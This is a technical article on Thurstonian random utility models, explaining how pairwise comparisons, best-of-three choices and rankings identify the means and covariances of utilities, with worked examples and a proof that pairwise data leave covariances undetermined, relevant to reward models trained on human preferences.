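# Identifying the distribution of utilities from pairwise and triplet choices

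## Utilities, choices and what it means to identify a distribution

A random utility model is a statistical model of how people choose. It assumes that each person has a utility for each alternative, a number measuring how much they value it, and picks the available alternative with the highest utility. Analysts see only the choices, so they treat the utilities as random and look for the distribution that would produce those choices. Psychologists have used such models since the 1920s to measure impressions such as the heaviness of a weight or the quality of handwriting. Economists later used them to forecast how people travel, and AI developers now use them to train language models on human judgments.

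Suppose that a thousand people compare three answers to the same question, two at a time, and every pair splits 500 to 500. Several different populations could produce these counts. People might see hardly any difference between the answers and pick almost at random. They might disagree strongly, with every answer having devoted supporters and equally devoted opponents. Or the first two answers might be near copies, so that whoever likes one likes the other, and people disagree mainly about the third. Choices never reveal the absolute strength of a feeling, but the right kind of choices can reveal the pattern of disagreement.

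### From utilities to choice probabilities

Means, variances and covariances describe the distribution. The mean μ_i is the average utility of alternative i, and the variance Σ_ii measures how widely the utilities of i spread around that average. The covariance Σ_ij is positive if people who value i more than average also tend to value j more than average, and negative if they tend to value j less than average. For n alternatives, the means form a list μ, and the variances and covariances form an n-by-n table, the covariance matrix Σ. A Thurstonian model also assumes that the utilities are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Econometricians call this model the multinomial probit.

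Normality makes pairs easy to handle. A person chooses i over j when the utility of i minus the utility of j is above zero. This difference is itself normal, with mean μ_i − μ_j and with the difference variance

s_ij² = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij.

Dividing the difference by its standard deviation s_ij puts it on a standard scale and gives the pair formula:

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij).

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one that lies below z. It is 50 percent for z = 0 and about 84 percent for z = 1. The fraction inside the brackets is the pair score z_ij. An analyst who knows the choice probability can look up the pair score in a table of the normal distribution. But the score is the ratio of the gap between the means to the spread, so a small gap with a small spread can give the same score as a large gap with a large spread.

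Covariance enters through s_ij. Take two alternatives whose means lie 0.5 apart and whose variances are both 1. If their utilities are uncorrelated, s_ij is about 1.41 and 64 percent of people choose the alternative with the higher mean. With a correlation of 0.9, s_ij falls to about 0.45 and the share rises to 87 percent, because the difference between the two utilities varies less from person to person. This information disappears in the case of the three answers, because their means are equal. The pair score is then zero whatever the spread, and the formula returns 50 percent for every possible Σ. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) makes this point on the way to a general proof that pairwise counts do not suffice.

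### Thurstone's law and its cases

The pair formula is nearly a century old. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published it in 1927 as the law of comparative judgment. An observer who compares the same two weights many times does not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, concluded that the impression a stimulus makes must fluctuate from one occasion to the next. He named the standard deviation of these fluctuations the discriminal dispersion and wrote the law as

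S_1 − S_2 = x_12 · √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2).

The scale values S are the means, the dispersions σ are the standard deviations, r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and x_12 is the pair score. Moving the square root to the other side gives the pair formula.

Thurstone saw that he would always have more unknowns than equations. With n specimens there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives one equation but also adds its own unknown correlation. He therefore described five cases, most of which add an assumption to make the equations solvable. In Case I, a single observer judges every pair many times, and Thurstone assumed one constant correlation for the whole series, so five specimens give ten equations for nine unknowns. Case II applies the same equation to a group in which each person judges each pair once.

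Cases III and V matter most for what follows. Case III sets all correlations to zero and lets the dispersions differ. Thurstone justified the zero correlations by describing two opposing effects. An observer in a generous mood rates both specimens higher, while contrast makes a fine specimen lower the impression of its neighbour. He expected little correlation to remain for complex material such as handwriting. Case IV is a linear approximation to Case III for dispersions that differ only moderately. Case V also assumes equal dispersions, which reduces the law to S_1 − S_2 = 1.4142 · x_12, with the common dispersion as the unit. Thurstone considered Case V good enough for coarse scaling but warned against assuming it without an experimental test.

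Thurstone's companion paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which Case V produces the wrong distances. Of three specimens, the second has one and a half times the dispersion of the first, and the third has one and a half times that of the second. Thurstone placed them so that 71 percent of judgments favour the second over the first and 71 percent favour the third over the second. Case V turns these equal percentages into equal distances, but the true distance between the second and third specimens is one and a half times that between the first and second. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone returned to the choice between the two cases and set out a criterion for deciding which fits a given set of data.

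Having as many equations as unknowns also does not guarantee identification. Under Case III, four specimens yield six equations for six unknowns, but if all six pairs split evenly, each equation reduces to an equality between two means, and the dispersions cannot be determined.

### Bradley-Terry, logit and the red bus

Much of the later literature works with a simpler formula, in which the probability of choosing i over j depends on μ_i − μ_j alone. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, shows the family resemblance: a normal curve applied to the difference gives the simple Thurstone model, and a logistic curve gives the Bradley-Terry model,

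P(i over j) = e^μ_i / (e^μ_i + e^μ_j).

Her running example is a survey of 303 Vienna economics students who compared six European universities in pairs. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. The simple Thurstone model, with s_ij set to 1, gives London a worth of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the probability of choosing London is Φ(0.421), or 66 percent. The observed share is also 66 percent if the undecided students are split equally between the two. This good fit doesn't show whether students who like London also tend to like Paris, because the model doesn't represent such a tendency.

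The logit model extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets. Each alternative's share is e^μ_i divided by the sum of the same expression over all the alternatives on offer. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula in 1974 from utility maximisation. According to the background paper on his 2000 economics award (Nobel Prize, 2018), it follows from one assumption, that the random parts of the utilities are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a skewed bell curve. The formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between the shares of two alternatives stays the same whatever else is on offer. This is convenient because an analyst can estimate the contrast between two alternatives using only the people who chose one of them.

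It is also often wrong, as Gerard Debreu first objected in 1960. In the standard example, given in Bierlaire's *Nested logit models*, commuters choose between a car and a bus with equal travel times, so each has a share of one half. If the operator then offers both red and blue buses, the car's share drops to one third under the logit model, although people who preferred driving have no new reason to switch. The model treats the second bus's utility as an independent draw, with its own chance of being the highest, but a commuter who dislikes one bus also dislikes the other.

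Replacing the Gumbel distribution with a normal one would not fix this, because Case V also gives three equally good, independent alternatives one third each. The fix is to let the utilities be correlated. If the two buses have a correlation of 0.9, the car is uncorrelated with both, and all means and variances are equal, a Thurstonian model gives the car a share of about 45 percent. As the correlation between the buses approaches 1, the car's share approaches one half, while all three pairs still split evenly.

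Reward models for AI systems usually use the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a neural network to score responses so that the formula gives the recorded preferences the highest possible probability. The score serves as the reward in further training of the language model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues treat each combination of prompt and response as one alternative. They object that independence of irrelevant alternatives in this setting amounts to assuming that all users share a single utility function.

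### Two readings of the randomness

So far "random" has had two meanings. In the first, each person has fixed utilities that differ from other people's, and the randomness comes from not knowing which person will answer. In the second, a person's own utilities vary from moment to moment, so the same person may answer the same question differently tomorrow. The Nobel Prize paper attributes the second view to psychologists, who took individual choice to be intrinsically probabilistic, and the first to McFadden, who treated individual choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about people and alternatives.

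Thurstone's Case I concerns the fluctuations of one observer, and his Case II concerns a group. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* then applied Case V to a group of observers, although the law had begun with one person's repeated judgments. Thurstone could define the scale so that one observer's fluctuations are normal, but for a group normality is a real assumption, which he called safe only if prejudices for or against some element of the specimen do not split the group. Such a split is easy to imagine on many questions that people put to language models.

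Depending on the reading, a positive covariance between two answers may mean that the same people like both or that the same moods favour both. If both sources are present and independent, Σ is the sum of a between-person and a within-person covariance matrix, and data with one answer per person depend only on that sum. For the thousand people, linking answers to the people who gave them would help distinguish the two sources. With fixed utilities and no ties, nobody can prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. If every comparison draws fresh utilities, about 250 of the thousand people will give such a circular set of answers. Only the stable, between-person part is useful to a developer who wants to adapt a system to individual users.

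### Identification, estimation and the kinds of data

A distribution is identifiable from a given kind of data if no other distribution in the model produces the same probabilities for those data. Identifiability therefore depends on the model as well as the data. The definition assumes unlimited data, so every choice probability is known exactly. If two different pairs of μ and Σ fit those probabilities exactly, no method of analysis can decide between them. Under Case V, pairwise counts identify the means, apart from a zero point and a unit, but only because the analyst has fixed Σ by assumption.

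Estimation is the separate problem of getting close to the right values with limited data. In Thurstone's example, if the dispersions grow as he supposed, 84.5 percent of judgments favour the third specimen over the first, whereas Case V, fitted to the two shares of 71 percent, predicts 86.6 percent. Because these probabilities differ, enough judgments would show that Case V is wrong. With only a thousand, the standard error of such a share is about 1.1 percentage points, so a gap of 2.1 points could easily be chance. For the three answers that all split evenly, however, even a million more anonymous comparisons would not help determine Σ.

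Four kinds of data recur in the following sections. The last column of the table gives the number of independent proportions each kind provides for three alternatives.

| Kind of data | What one record contains | Independent proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairs | Two alternatives and the winner, with no link to the person's other answers | 3 |
| Best-of-three choices | Three alternatives and the winner | 2 |
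| Full rankings of three | The complete order of three alternatives | 5 |
| Linked comparisons | One person's answers to all three pairs | 7 |

Best-of-three choices look like the poorest of the four, but they combine well with pairs. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the identity

P(i first, j second, k third) = P(j over k) − P(j best of three).

Alternative j beats k in three of the six possible orders, and j comes first in two of these. The third is i, j, k, so its probability is the share choosing j over k minus the share choosing j from all three. Pair shares and best-of-three shares together therefore give the probability of every complete order, as long as the same distribution of utilities governs both tasks. The commuter example shows where triplets help. If the three utilities are independent, each order has a probability of one sixth, and a third of commuters rank the car between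 the two buses. With the correlation of 0.9, only about a tenth do, because commuters value the two buses almost equally and the car's utility rarely falls between theirs.

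## Fix the zero point and scale that choices cannot reveal

Even complete rankings from an unlimited number of people would not fully determine μ and Σ. Some changes to the utilities leave everyone's ranking the same, so no data on choices can detect them. Analysts therefore need a normalisation, a convention for picking one set of parameter values from all those that produce the same choices. Different fields use different conventions, and with the same data, the correlation between the utilities of two alternatives can be 0.9 under one convention and zero under another.

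### Why shifts and rescaling change no choice

If a person's utilities for three answers are 5, 3 and 2, adding 4 to each gives 9, 7 and 6. The order is unchanged, so the person makes the same choice from any set of these answers. The added amount can differ from person to person and can even depend on the person's utilities. Cattelan points out that someone who likes every item and someone who dislikes every item can make identical choices. In her example of two beverage studies, an analyst can combine the comparisons only if at least one beverage appears in both, because nothing else connects the two zero points. Separating what people like from what they dislike requires further choice experiments or further assumptions.

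Multiplying all utilities by a positive number also preserves the order. The utilities 50, 30 and 20 lead to the same choices as 5, 3 and 2, so mild disagreement in a population looks the same as intense disagreement if all differences grow in proportion. Each person could even have a separate multiplier, but then the utilities would generally no longer follow a bell curve, as the Thurstonian model requires. Within that model, choices therefore cannot reveal each person's shift or the single multiplier for the whole population.

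To see the effect on the parameters, let X_i be the utility of alternative i, t the multiplier and A the random shift, with A and the utilities jointly normal. The new utility is tX_i + A, and the new parameters are

μ_i′ = tμ_i + a

Σ_ij′ = t²Σ_ij + d_i + d_j.

Here a is the mean of A, and d_i is the covariance of A with tX_i plus half the variance of A. A shift can therefore alter every variance and every covariance. In the difference between two alternatives, however, a, d_i and d_j all cancel:

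μ_i′ − μ_j′ = t(μ_i − μ_j)

s_ij′² = t²s_ij².

The pair score doesn't change at all, because the mean difference and its standard deviation both grow by the factor t.

A ranking depends only on the signs of the differences between utilities. Under joint normality, the means, variances and covariances of these differences fix their whole distribution. The covariances add nothing new, because they follow from the difference variances. For two differences that share alternative i,

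Cov(X_i − X_j, X_i − X_k) = (s_ij² + s_ik² − s_jk²)/2.

Choices can therefore reveal at most the mean differences, up to a factor t, and the difference variances, up to t², with the same t for all of them. A given kind of data may reveal less.

A normalisation must fix n + 2 of the n + n(n + 1)/2 numbers in μ and Σ. The data can determine only n − 1 independent mean differences and n(n − 1)/2 difference variances, less one number for the free scale. For three alternatives, the normalisation fixes five of the nine numbers and leaves four for the data to determine.

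### Two covariance matrices for the same choices

Suppose that the utilities of three alternatives all have variance 1. Alternatives 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, and alternative 3 is independent of both. The difference variances are

s_12² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

s_13² = s_23² = 1 + 1 = 2.

Now suppose that all three utilities are independent, with variances 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. The difference variances are 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and 0.2 + 1.8 = 2, as before. With the same means, the two populations make the same choices from every set. The shift from the first matrix to the second has d_1 = d_2 = −0.4 and d_3 = 0.4. It removes the covariance of 0.8, lowers the first two variances by 0.8 and raises the third by the same amount.

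So choices can't reveal whether people who value alternative 1 highly also tend to value alternative 2 highly. They can show that the utility gap between 1 and 2 varies much less across people than the gap between either of them and 3. In the red bus example, the utilities of the two buses had a correlation of 0.9, and about 45 percent of commuters still chose the car. Independent utilities with variances of 0.1 for each bus and 1.9 for the car give the same share. Either correlated utilities or independent utilities with unequal variances can therefore describe why the second bus takes riders mostly from the first.

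### Three conventions and how to convert between them

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues centre the utilities by subtracting each person's average utility over all n alternatives, so each person's utilities sum to zero. The means therefore sum to zero, and so does every row of Σ, which they write as Σ1 = 0, where 1 is a column of ones. To fix the scale, they require the trace of Σ, which is the sum of the variances, to equal n. This convention treats all alternatives alike.

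Their identification proof also shows how to rebuild the centred matrix from the difference variances. Before rescaling, its trace T is the sum of s_ij² over all pairs, divided by n. The entries are

Σ_ii = (s_i1² + … + s_in² − T)/n

Σ_ij = (Σ_ii + Σ_jj − s_ij²)/2.

In the example, T = 4.4/3, or about 1.467. The difference variances involving alternative 1 add up to 2.4, so its centred variance is (2.4 − 1.467)/3 = 0.311. For alternative 3 they add up to 4, which gives 0.844. Multiplying everything by 3/1.467 brings the trace to 3 and yields this matrix:

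| | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative 1 | 0.636 | 0.227 | −0.864 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.227 | 0.636 | −0.864 |
| Alternative 3 | −0.864 | −0.864 | 1.727 |

The correlation between alternatives 1 and 2 is now 0.227/0.636, or 0.36. The means are simpler to recover, because the centred mean of an alternative is the average of its mean differences from all n alternatives, itself included. Multiplying Σ by a factor also requires multiplying the means by the square root of that factor.

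Econometricians usually prefer a reference alternative. They subtract its utility from all the others, so that its own utility is zero for everyone. To get from the centred parameters to this form with alternative n as the reference, compute

μ_i(ref) = μ_i − μ_n

Σ_ij(ref) = Σ_ij − Σ_in − Σ_jn + Σ_nn

and then fix the scale, for instance by dividing Σ so that the first variance is 1. To go back, subtract the average of the means from every mean. In the matrix, subtract the average of row i and the average of row j from entry ij, and add the average of all entries. Finally, rescale to trace n. With alternative 3 as the reference, the example gives variances of 1 for alternatives 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.9 between them. That number has a concrete meaning under any convention: it is the correlation between how much people prefer 1 to 3 and how much they prefer 2 to 3.

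A third family of conventions comes from psychometrics, where researchers like to report a correlation matrix. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, set all the variances to 1. Each correlation then follows from the variance of a utility difference, ρ_ij = 1 − s_ij²/2. Unit variances don't fix the scale, because multiplying every 1 − ρ_ij by the same positive number c fits the data equally well, as long as the resulting correlation matrix is valid. In the example, the matrix stays valid for c up to 1.9, so the correlation between alternatives 1 and 2 can be anywhere from 0.62 to just below 1. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández therefore also require the first alternative's correlations with all the others to sum to 1, which gives 0.83 for alternatives 1 and 2. They mention a simpler option,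 setting the correlation between the first and last alternatives to zero, which gives 0.80.

The table collects the results for the example. All rows describe the same choices.

| Convention | Variances of 1, 2 and 3 | Correlation of 1 and 2 | Correlation of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit variances, zero correlation of 1 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Unit variances, correlations with 1 sum to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
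| Independent utilities | 0.2, 0.2, 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred, trace 3 | 0.636, 0.636, 1.727 | 0.36 | −0.82 |
| Reference alternative 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | undefined |
| Reference alternative 1 | 0, 0.2, 1 | undefined | 0.22 |

Centring produces negative correlations even when people's tastes for different alternatives are unrelated. If n utilities are independent and have equal variances, centring gives each pair a correlation of −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three alternatives. The correlation between two centred utilities also depends on which other alternatives are in the study. If a study contained only alternatives 1 and 2, their correlation after centring would always be −1.

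The sum constraint can be impossible to satisfy, although Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández state that it can recover any covariance matrix. For example, if the first of five alternatives is nearly identical to three others and very different from the remaining one, three of its correlations are close to 1. The fourth would then have to be about −2, but a correlation cannot be below −1.

Statistical software has a similar choice built in, which is easy to miss. SAS's *The MDC Procedure* documents a convention that sets the variances of two alternatives to 1 and gives one of the two zero covariance with all the others. Changing only which alternatives fill these roles changes the results. If alternatives 1 and 3 get the unit variances and 3 gets the zero covariances, the example returns the correlation of 0.8. If alternatives 1 and 2 get the unit variances and 1 gets the zero covariances, the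 variances are 1, 1 and 9 and every correlation is zero.

### Why the centred matrix has rank n − 1

The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which the utilities vary. Centred utilities always sum to zero, so they cannot all rise together, and the rank is at most n − 1. Centring therefore lowers the rank of the covariance matrix of n independent utilities from n to n − 1, but loses no information about choices. *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data* (Maydeu-Olivares) reaches the same number by counting pairwise differences. There are n(n − 1)/2 differences between n utilities, but only n − 1 are free, because the rest are sums of these.

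Cherapanamjeri and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the rank is exactly n − 1. This rules out some populations, such as one in which everyone values alternative 1 more than alternative 2 by the same amount. There, s_12 would be zero and nobody would choose 2 over 1. With three alternatives and rank 1, everyone's utility differences would lie on a single line, which can pass through at most four of the six possible orders, so at least two orders would never occur. With rank 2, all six orders have positive probability, and the identification proof for three alternatives uses this.

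### Tsai's equivalence classes and what a correlation can mean

The psychometrician Rung-Ching Tsai turned these symmetries into a classification of models. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, grouped covariance matrices into equivalence classes and worked out the complete classes of Case V and Case III. Matrices in the same class are interchangeable as explanations of rankings. A later paper, Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, extended the approach to studies in which each person judges every possible pair. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, give the resulting rule:

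Σ_2 = cΣ_1 + d1′ + 1d′.

The number c is positive, and d is any list of n numbers that keeps Σ_2 a valid covariance matrix. Entry by entry, this is the shift and scale formula above, with c = t². The class of Case V therefore contains every covariance matrix that gives all differences between two utilities the same variance, whether or not the utilities are correlated.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt illustrate this with 57 Spanish psychology students' rankings of four career areas (academic, clinical, educational and industrial). Case V was the simplest model that fitted, which at first suggested that the students' preferences were unrelated and that no area could substitute for another. They then applied Tsai's rule with c = 2 and an arbitrary d. The new matrix fits equally well, but it gives a correlation of about 0.36 between clinical and industrial and −0.25 between academic and educational.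 They concluded that the data are consistent with independent preferences but cannot establish them. A safer description is that all six difference variances are equal, so no two areas are closer than any other two.

A rejection of independence is more informative than a good fit, because if no matrix with independent utilities explains the choices, the utilities must be correlated under every convention. This happened in a second study, where 294 Spanish students compared seven compact cars in all 21 pairs and Case III did not fit. The size and order of the covariances can still change with the convention, because d can add different amounts to different covariances. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt fixed the covariance between the Citroën AX and the Volkswagen Polo at zero and estimated 0.25 for the AX and the Peugeot 106 and −0.35 for the AX and the Seat Ibiza. They read these as stronger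 and weaker associations than the one between the AX and the Polo, but another convention could reverse that order. They also note that the variances of utility differences avoid this problem. Calculated from their estimates, these variances are about 1.5 for the AX and the Peugeot, 2 for the AX and the Polo and 3 for the AX and the Ibiza, and their ratios are the same under every convention.

Even statistical significance can depend on the convention. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández analysed the answers of 96 female college students who chose, from every pair of six celebrities, the one with whom they would rather spend an hour in conversation. Their first solution gave Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton a correlation of −0.37. Expecting a stronger opposition, they increased c to 1.10, the largest value that kept the matrix valid. The correlation became −0.51 with exactly the same fit, so the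 change reflects the researchers' expectation rather than an additional finding about the students. In the first solution, preferences for the speed skater Bonnie Blair had significant positive correlations with preferences for everyone except Clinton. In the second, none of Blair's correlations was significant, but preferences for Clinton and the tennis player Jennifer Capriati had a significant negative correlation.

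### Bunch's warning about counting parameters

Econometricians met the same problem when they began fitting the multinomial probit to travel choices. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, showed that n + 2 parameters must be fixed and listed published studies that had missed this. One study of choices between two modes of travel treated a covariance parameter as free, although with two alternatives none is left to estimate once the scale is fixed.

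Bunch recommended first estimating the covariance matrix of the utility differences from a reference alternative, then comparing normalisations. In his example, alternative 3 is the reference, the two differences have variances 1.5 and 1.2, and their covariance is −0.4. Both differences contain the utility of alternative 3, so if the utilities were independent, this covariance would equal that utility's variance. The three utilities would then need variances of 1.9, 1.6 and −0.4, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. A program that searches directly for independent utilities would probably stop at the edge of the permitted range, and the analyst might never learn why.

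Fixing the right number of parameters also doesn't guarantee that the data can determine the rest. For three alternatives, Σ has two free parameters once the shift and the scale are fixed. A textbook of 1979 proposed a matrix with exactly two. It gives alternatives 1 and 2 unit variances and a correlation ρ, and makes alternative 3 independent with variance v. The difference variances are then

s_12² = 2(1 − ρ)

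s_13² = s_23² = 1 + v.

Only their ratio affects choices, so the data determine one number, but the matrix has two unknowns. The example with correlation 0.8 has this form, with v = 1. A correlation of 0.5 with v = 4 fits the same choices, and so does a correlation of zero with v = 9. The matrix limits the possible choice probabilities by requiring s_13 to equal s_23, yet it still has one parameter too many. Bunch reports that other researchers had quoted this matrix and used it in a simulation study before anyone noticed the problem in 1985. To avoid the problem, he writes the difference variances as functions of the proposed parameters and checks that these functions can be inverted.

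Working with differences also makes separate studies comparable. Two research groups had fitted the multinomial probit to commuters in Washington, D.C., who could drive, share a ride or take the bus. One group used 100 observations and assumed independent utilities, while the other used 1,353 observations and allowed correlations, so their published covariance matrices had different forms. Bunch converted both to the reference form with the first variance set to 1. The second variance was then 1.51 in the smaller study and 1.21 in the larger one, with covariances of 0.50 and 0.45, and he saw no striking differences between the results. The larger study's estimates are also equivalent to independent utilities with variances 1, 1.38 and 0.82, so its correlations were not needed to explain the commuters' choices.

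## What anonymous pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

Complete rankings can reveal the mean differences and the difference variances, up to one common scale. Anonymous pairwise comparisons reveal only the pair score z_ij = (μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij for each pair, where s_ij is the spread of the utility difference. Adding alternatives doesn't separate the mean difference from the spread, because every new pair has its own spread.

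### Counting equations and unknowns

With n alternatives there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the data provide n(n − 1)/2 pair scores. The unknowns are n − 1 mean differences and n(n − 1)/2 difference variances, less one for the free scale. The unknowns therefore outnumber the scores by

(n − 1) + n(n − 1)/2 − 1 − n(n − 1)/2 = n − 2.

The number of scores equals the number of unknowns only when there are two alternatives. Three alternatives give three scores for four unknowns, and ten give 45 scores for 53 unknowns.

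This count applies when all the means differ. A pair with equal means has a score of zero whatever the value of s_ij, so the score doesn't constrain s_ij. If all the means are equal, as with the three answers that split every pair 500 to 500, the pairwise choices don't constrain the covariance matrix at all, and with ten such alternatives 44 parameters remain free. In general, if the means take m different values, the number of free parameters is m − 2 plus the number of pairs with equal means. This number is at least one when there are three or more alternatives.

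### Two models with the same pair shares

Suppose that 69 percent of people choose alternative 1 over 2, 69 percent choose 2 over 3, and 84 percent choose 1 over 3. The pair scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. At least two quite different models produce them:

- Model A has means 1, 0.5 and 0, and every spread is 1.
- Model B has means 1, 0.3 and 0, with s_12 = 1.4, s_23 = 0.6 and s_13 = 1.

In Model B, the score for alternatives 1 and 2 is 0.7/1.4 = 0.5 and the score for 2 and 3 is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, as in Model A. Alternative 2 is closer to 3 than it is in Model A, but the spreads differ to compensate. No number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish the two models, but the models predict different choices from the full set of three. The table gives the percentages, rounded to one decimal.

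| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| 2 over 3 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| 1 over 3 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 1 best of three | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| 2 best of three | 27.2 | 30.1 |
| 3 best of three | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Order 1, 2, 3 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| Order 1, 3, 2 | 21.1 | 29.6 |
| Order 2, 1, 3 | 21.1 | 15.5 |
| Order 2, 3, 1 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| Order 3, 1, 2 | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Order 3, 2, 1 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

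Alternative 3 is the favourite of about 97 people in a thousand under Model A but only 12 under Model B. To be someone's favourite, it must have a higher utility than both 1 and 2. In Model A, the utility differences 3 minus 1 and 3 minus 2 have a correlation of 0.5, so people who prefer 3 to one of the others often prefer it to both. In Model B, the correlation is −0.5. People disagree most about alternatives 1 and 2, and those who value 3 more than 1 tend to value 2 even more. The covariance matrices also differ. After centring, the utilities of 2 and 3 have a correlation of −0.5 in Model A and 0.35 in Model B, so anonymous pairwise comparisons don't determine even the sign of this correlation.

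A and B belong to a continuous family. Keep the means of 1 and 3 at 1 and 0, keep s_13 = 1, and let m be the mean of alternative 2. The pair scores then require

s_12 = 2(1 − m)

s_23 = 2m.

Only values of m between 0.25 and 0.75 give a possible set of spreads. The utility difference between 1 and 2 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 3 and between 3 and 2, and the standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations, so no spread can be larger than the other two together. Model A has m = 0.5 and Model B has m = 0.3. Across the whole family, the best-of-three share runs from 53 to 69 percent for alternative 1, from 27 to 31 percent for alternative 2, and from zero to 16 percent for alternative 3. The pairwise comparisons therefore do limit the best-of-three shares, but for the weakest alternative the limits are too wide to be of much use.

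### Why every Thurstonian model has such a family

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the ambiguity between A and B is general. For any Thurstonian model with three or more alternatives, centred and scaled as before and with a covariance matrix of rank n − 1, infinitely many other parameter values under the same normalisation give exactly the same probability for every pair.

Start with a model whose means all differ, and calculate its pair scores. None of them is zero. Now move the means slightly, by so little that their order stays the same, and call the new means μ_i′. Then reset every spread to

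s_ij′ = (μ_i′ − μ_j′)/z_ij.

The numerator and the denominator have the same sign, so the new spreads are positive, and the pair scores are unchanged by construction. We must still check that utilities with these spreads exist, because not every list of positive numbers is a possible list of spreads. Spreads of 1, 1 and 3, for example, break the rule that no spread exceeds the sum of the other two.

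To check this for any number of alternatives, take alternative 1 as the reference. The spreads then give the covariance matrix of the other n − 1 utilities:

Σ_ij(ref) = (s_1i² + s_1j² − s_ij²)/2.

Such a matrix is valid and has full rank if every weighted sum of these utilities has a positive variance, unless all the weights are zero. The original matrix meets this condition because of the assumption about its rank. The smallest variance among weighted sums whose squared weights add up to 1 is therefore positive, and slight changes to the matrix's entries change it only slightly. If the means move little enough, this smallest variance stays positive and the new spreads are possible.

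The new model must also differ from the old one by more than a shift or rescaling of utilities. With three or more alternatives, moving one mean while leaving two others in place achieves this because it changes the ratio between two mean differences, and shifts and rescalings preserve such ratios. Each size of move gives a different ratio, so there are infinitely many models.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues make the same argument with a fixed trace. They set the utility of alternative 1 to zero, vary the means of alternatives 2 to n − 1 freely, and use the trace to determine the variance and the mean of alternative n. The number of free means, n − 2, matches the count above.

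Equal means need separate treatment because the formula for the new spread would divide zero by zero. If i and j have equal means, half of all people choose i over j whatever the value of s_ij, so we can change s_ij slightly and keep all the other spreads and all the means fixed. The matrix stays valid for the same reason as before, and the change isn't a rescaling because the other spreads stay the same.

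In the covariance matrix, this change takes two forms. If neither i nor j is the reference alternative, adding a small δ to Σ_ij lowers s_ij² by 2δ and affects no other pair. If j is the reference, then s_ij² equals Σ_ii, so one has to raise Σ_ii by some small ν. That alone would also raise the difference variance between i and every other alternative l. To prevent this, each Σ_il must go up by ν/2:

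(Σ_ii + ν) + Σ_ll − 2(Σ_il + ν/2) = Σ_ii + Σ_ll − 2Σ_il.

In the preprint, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues mistakenly subtract ν/2 here instead of adding it. Subtracting would raise s_il² by 2ν and change the choice probabilities for every l whose mean differs from that of i. They make two more slips when restoring the trace. They divide the original matrix instead of the changed one, and they give the new trace as n + ν, although it is n − 1 + ν under the convention they use there. With these three corrections, the argument proves the theorem.

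A program that fits a Thurstonian model to pairwise data will usually still return a covariance matrix. But infinitely many other matrices would fit the pairs exactly as well, so the matrix the program returns depends on the starting values and the search method. A good fit or a larger sample doesn't make that matrix more trustworthy.

### What the pairs do fix

The pair scores are identified, and their signs give the order of the means. In the example, every model that fits gives alternative 1 a higher mean than 2, and 2 a higher mean than 3. The scores also restrict the spreads, sometimes tightly.

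He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a broad class of models with the same ratio form. They write the probability of choosing i over j as

P(i over j) = F((u(i) − u(j))/d(i, j)).

Here u(i) is the value of alternative i, and F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x). The number d(i, j) measures how different i and j are. The function d must behave like a distance, so d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k). The Thurstonian model belongs to this class, with the means as u, the spreads as d and Φ as F. The class also includes the nested logit model and several models of competition between shops or products at different locations.

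He and Natenzon prove that one condition on the pair shares, which they call moderate transitivity, characterises the whole class. If at least half of people choose i over j and at least half choose j over k, then the share choosing i over k must be larger than the smaller of those two shares, unless all three are equal. For example, if the two shares are 60 and 80 percent, more than 60 percent must choose i over k. Weak transitivity requires at least 50 percent, and strong transitivity requires at least 80.

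For a Thurstonian model the reason takes one line. The mean difference between i and k is the sum of the two smaller differences:

μ_i − μ_k = z_ij·s_ij + z_jk·s_jk.

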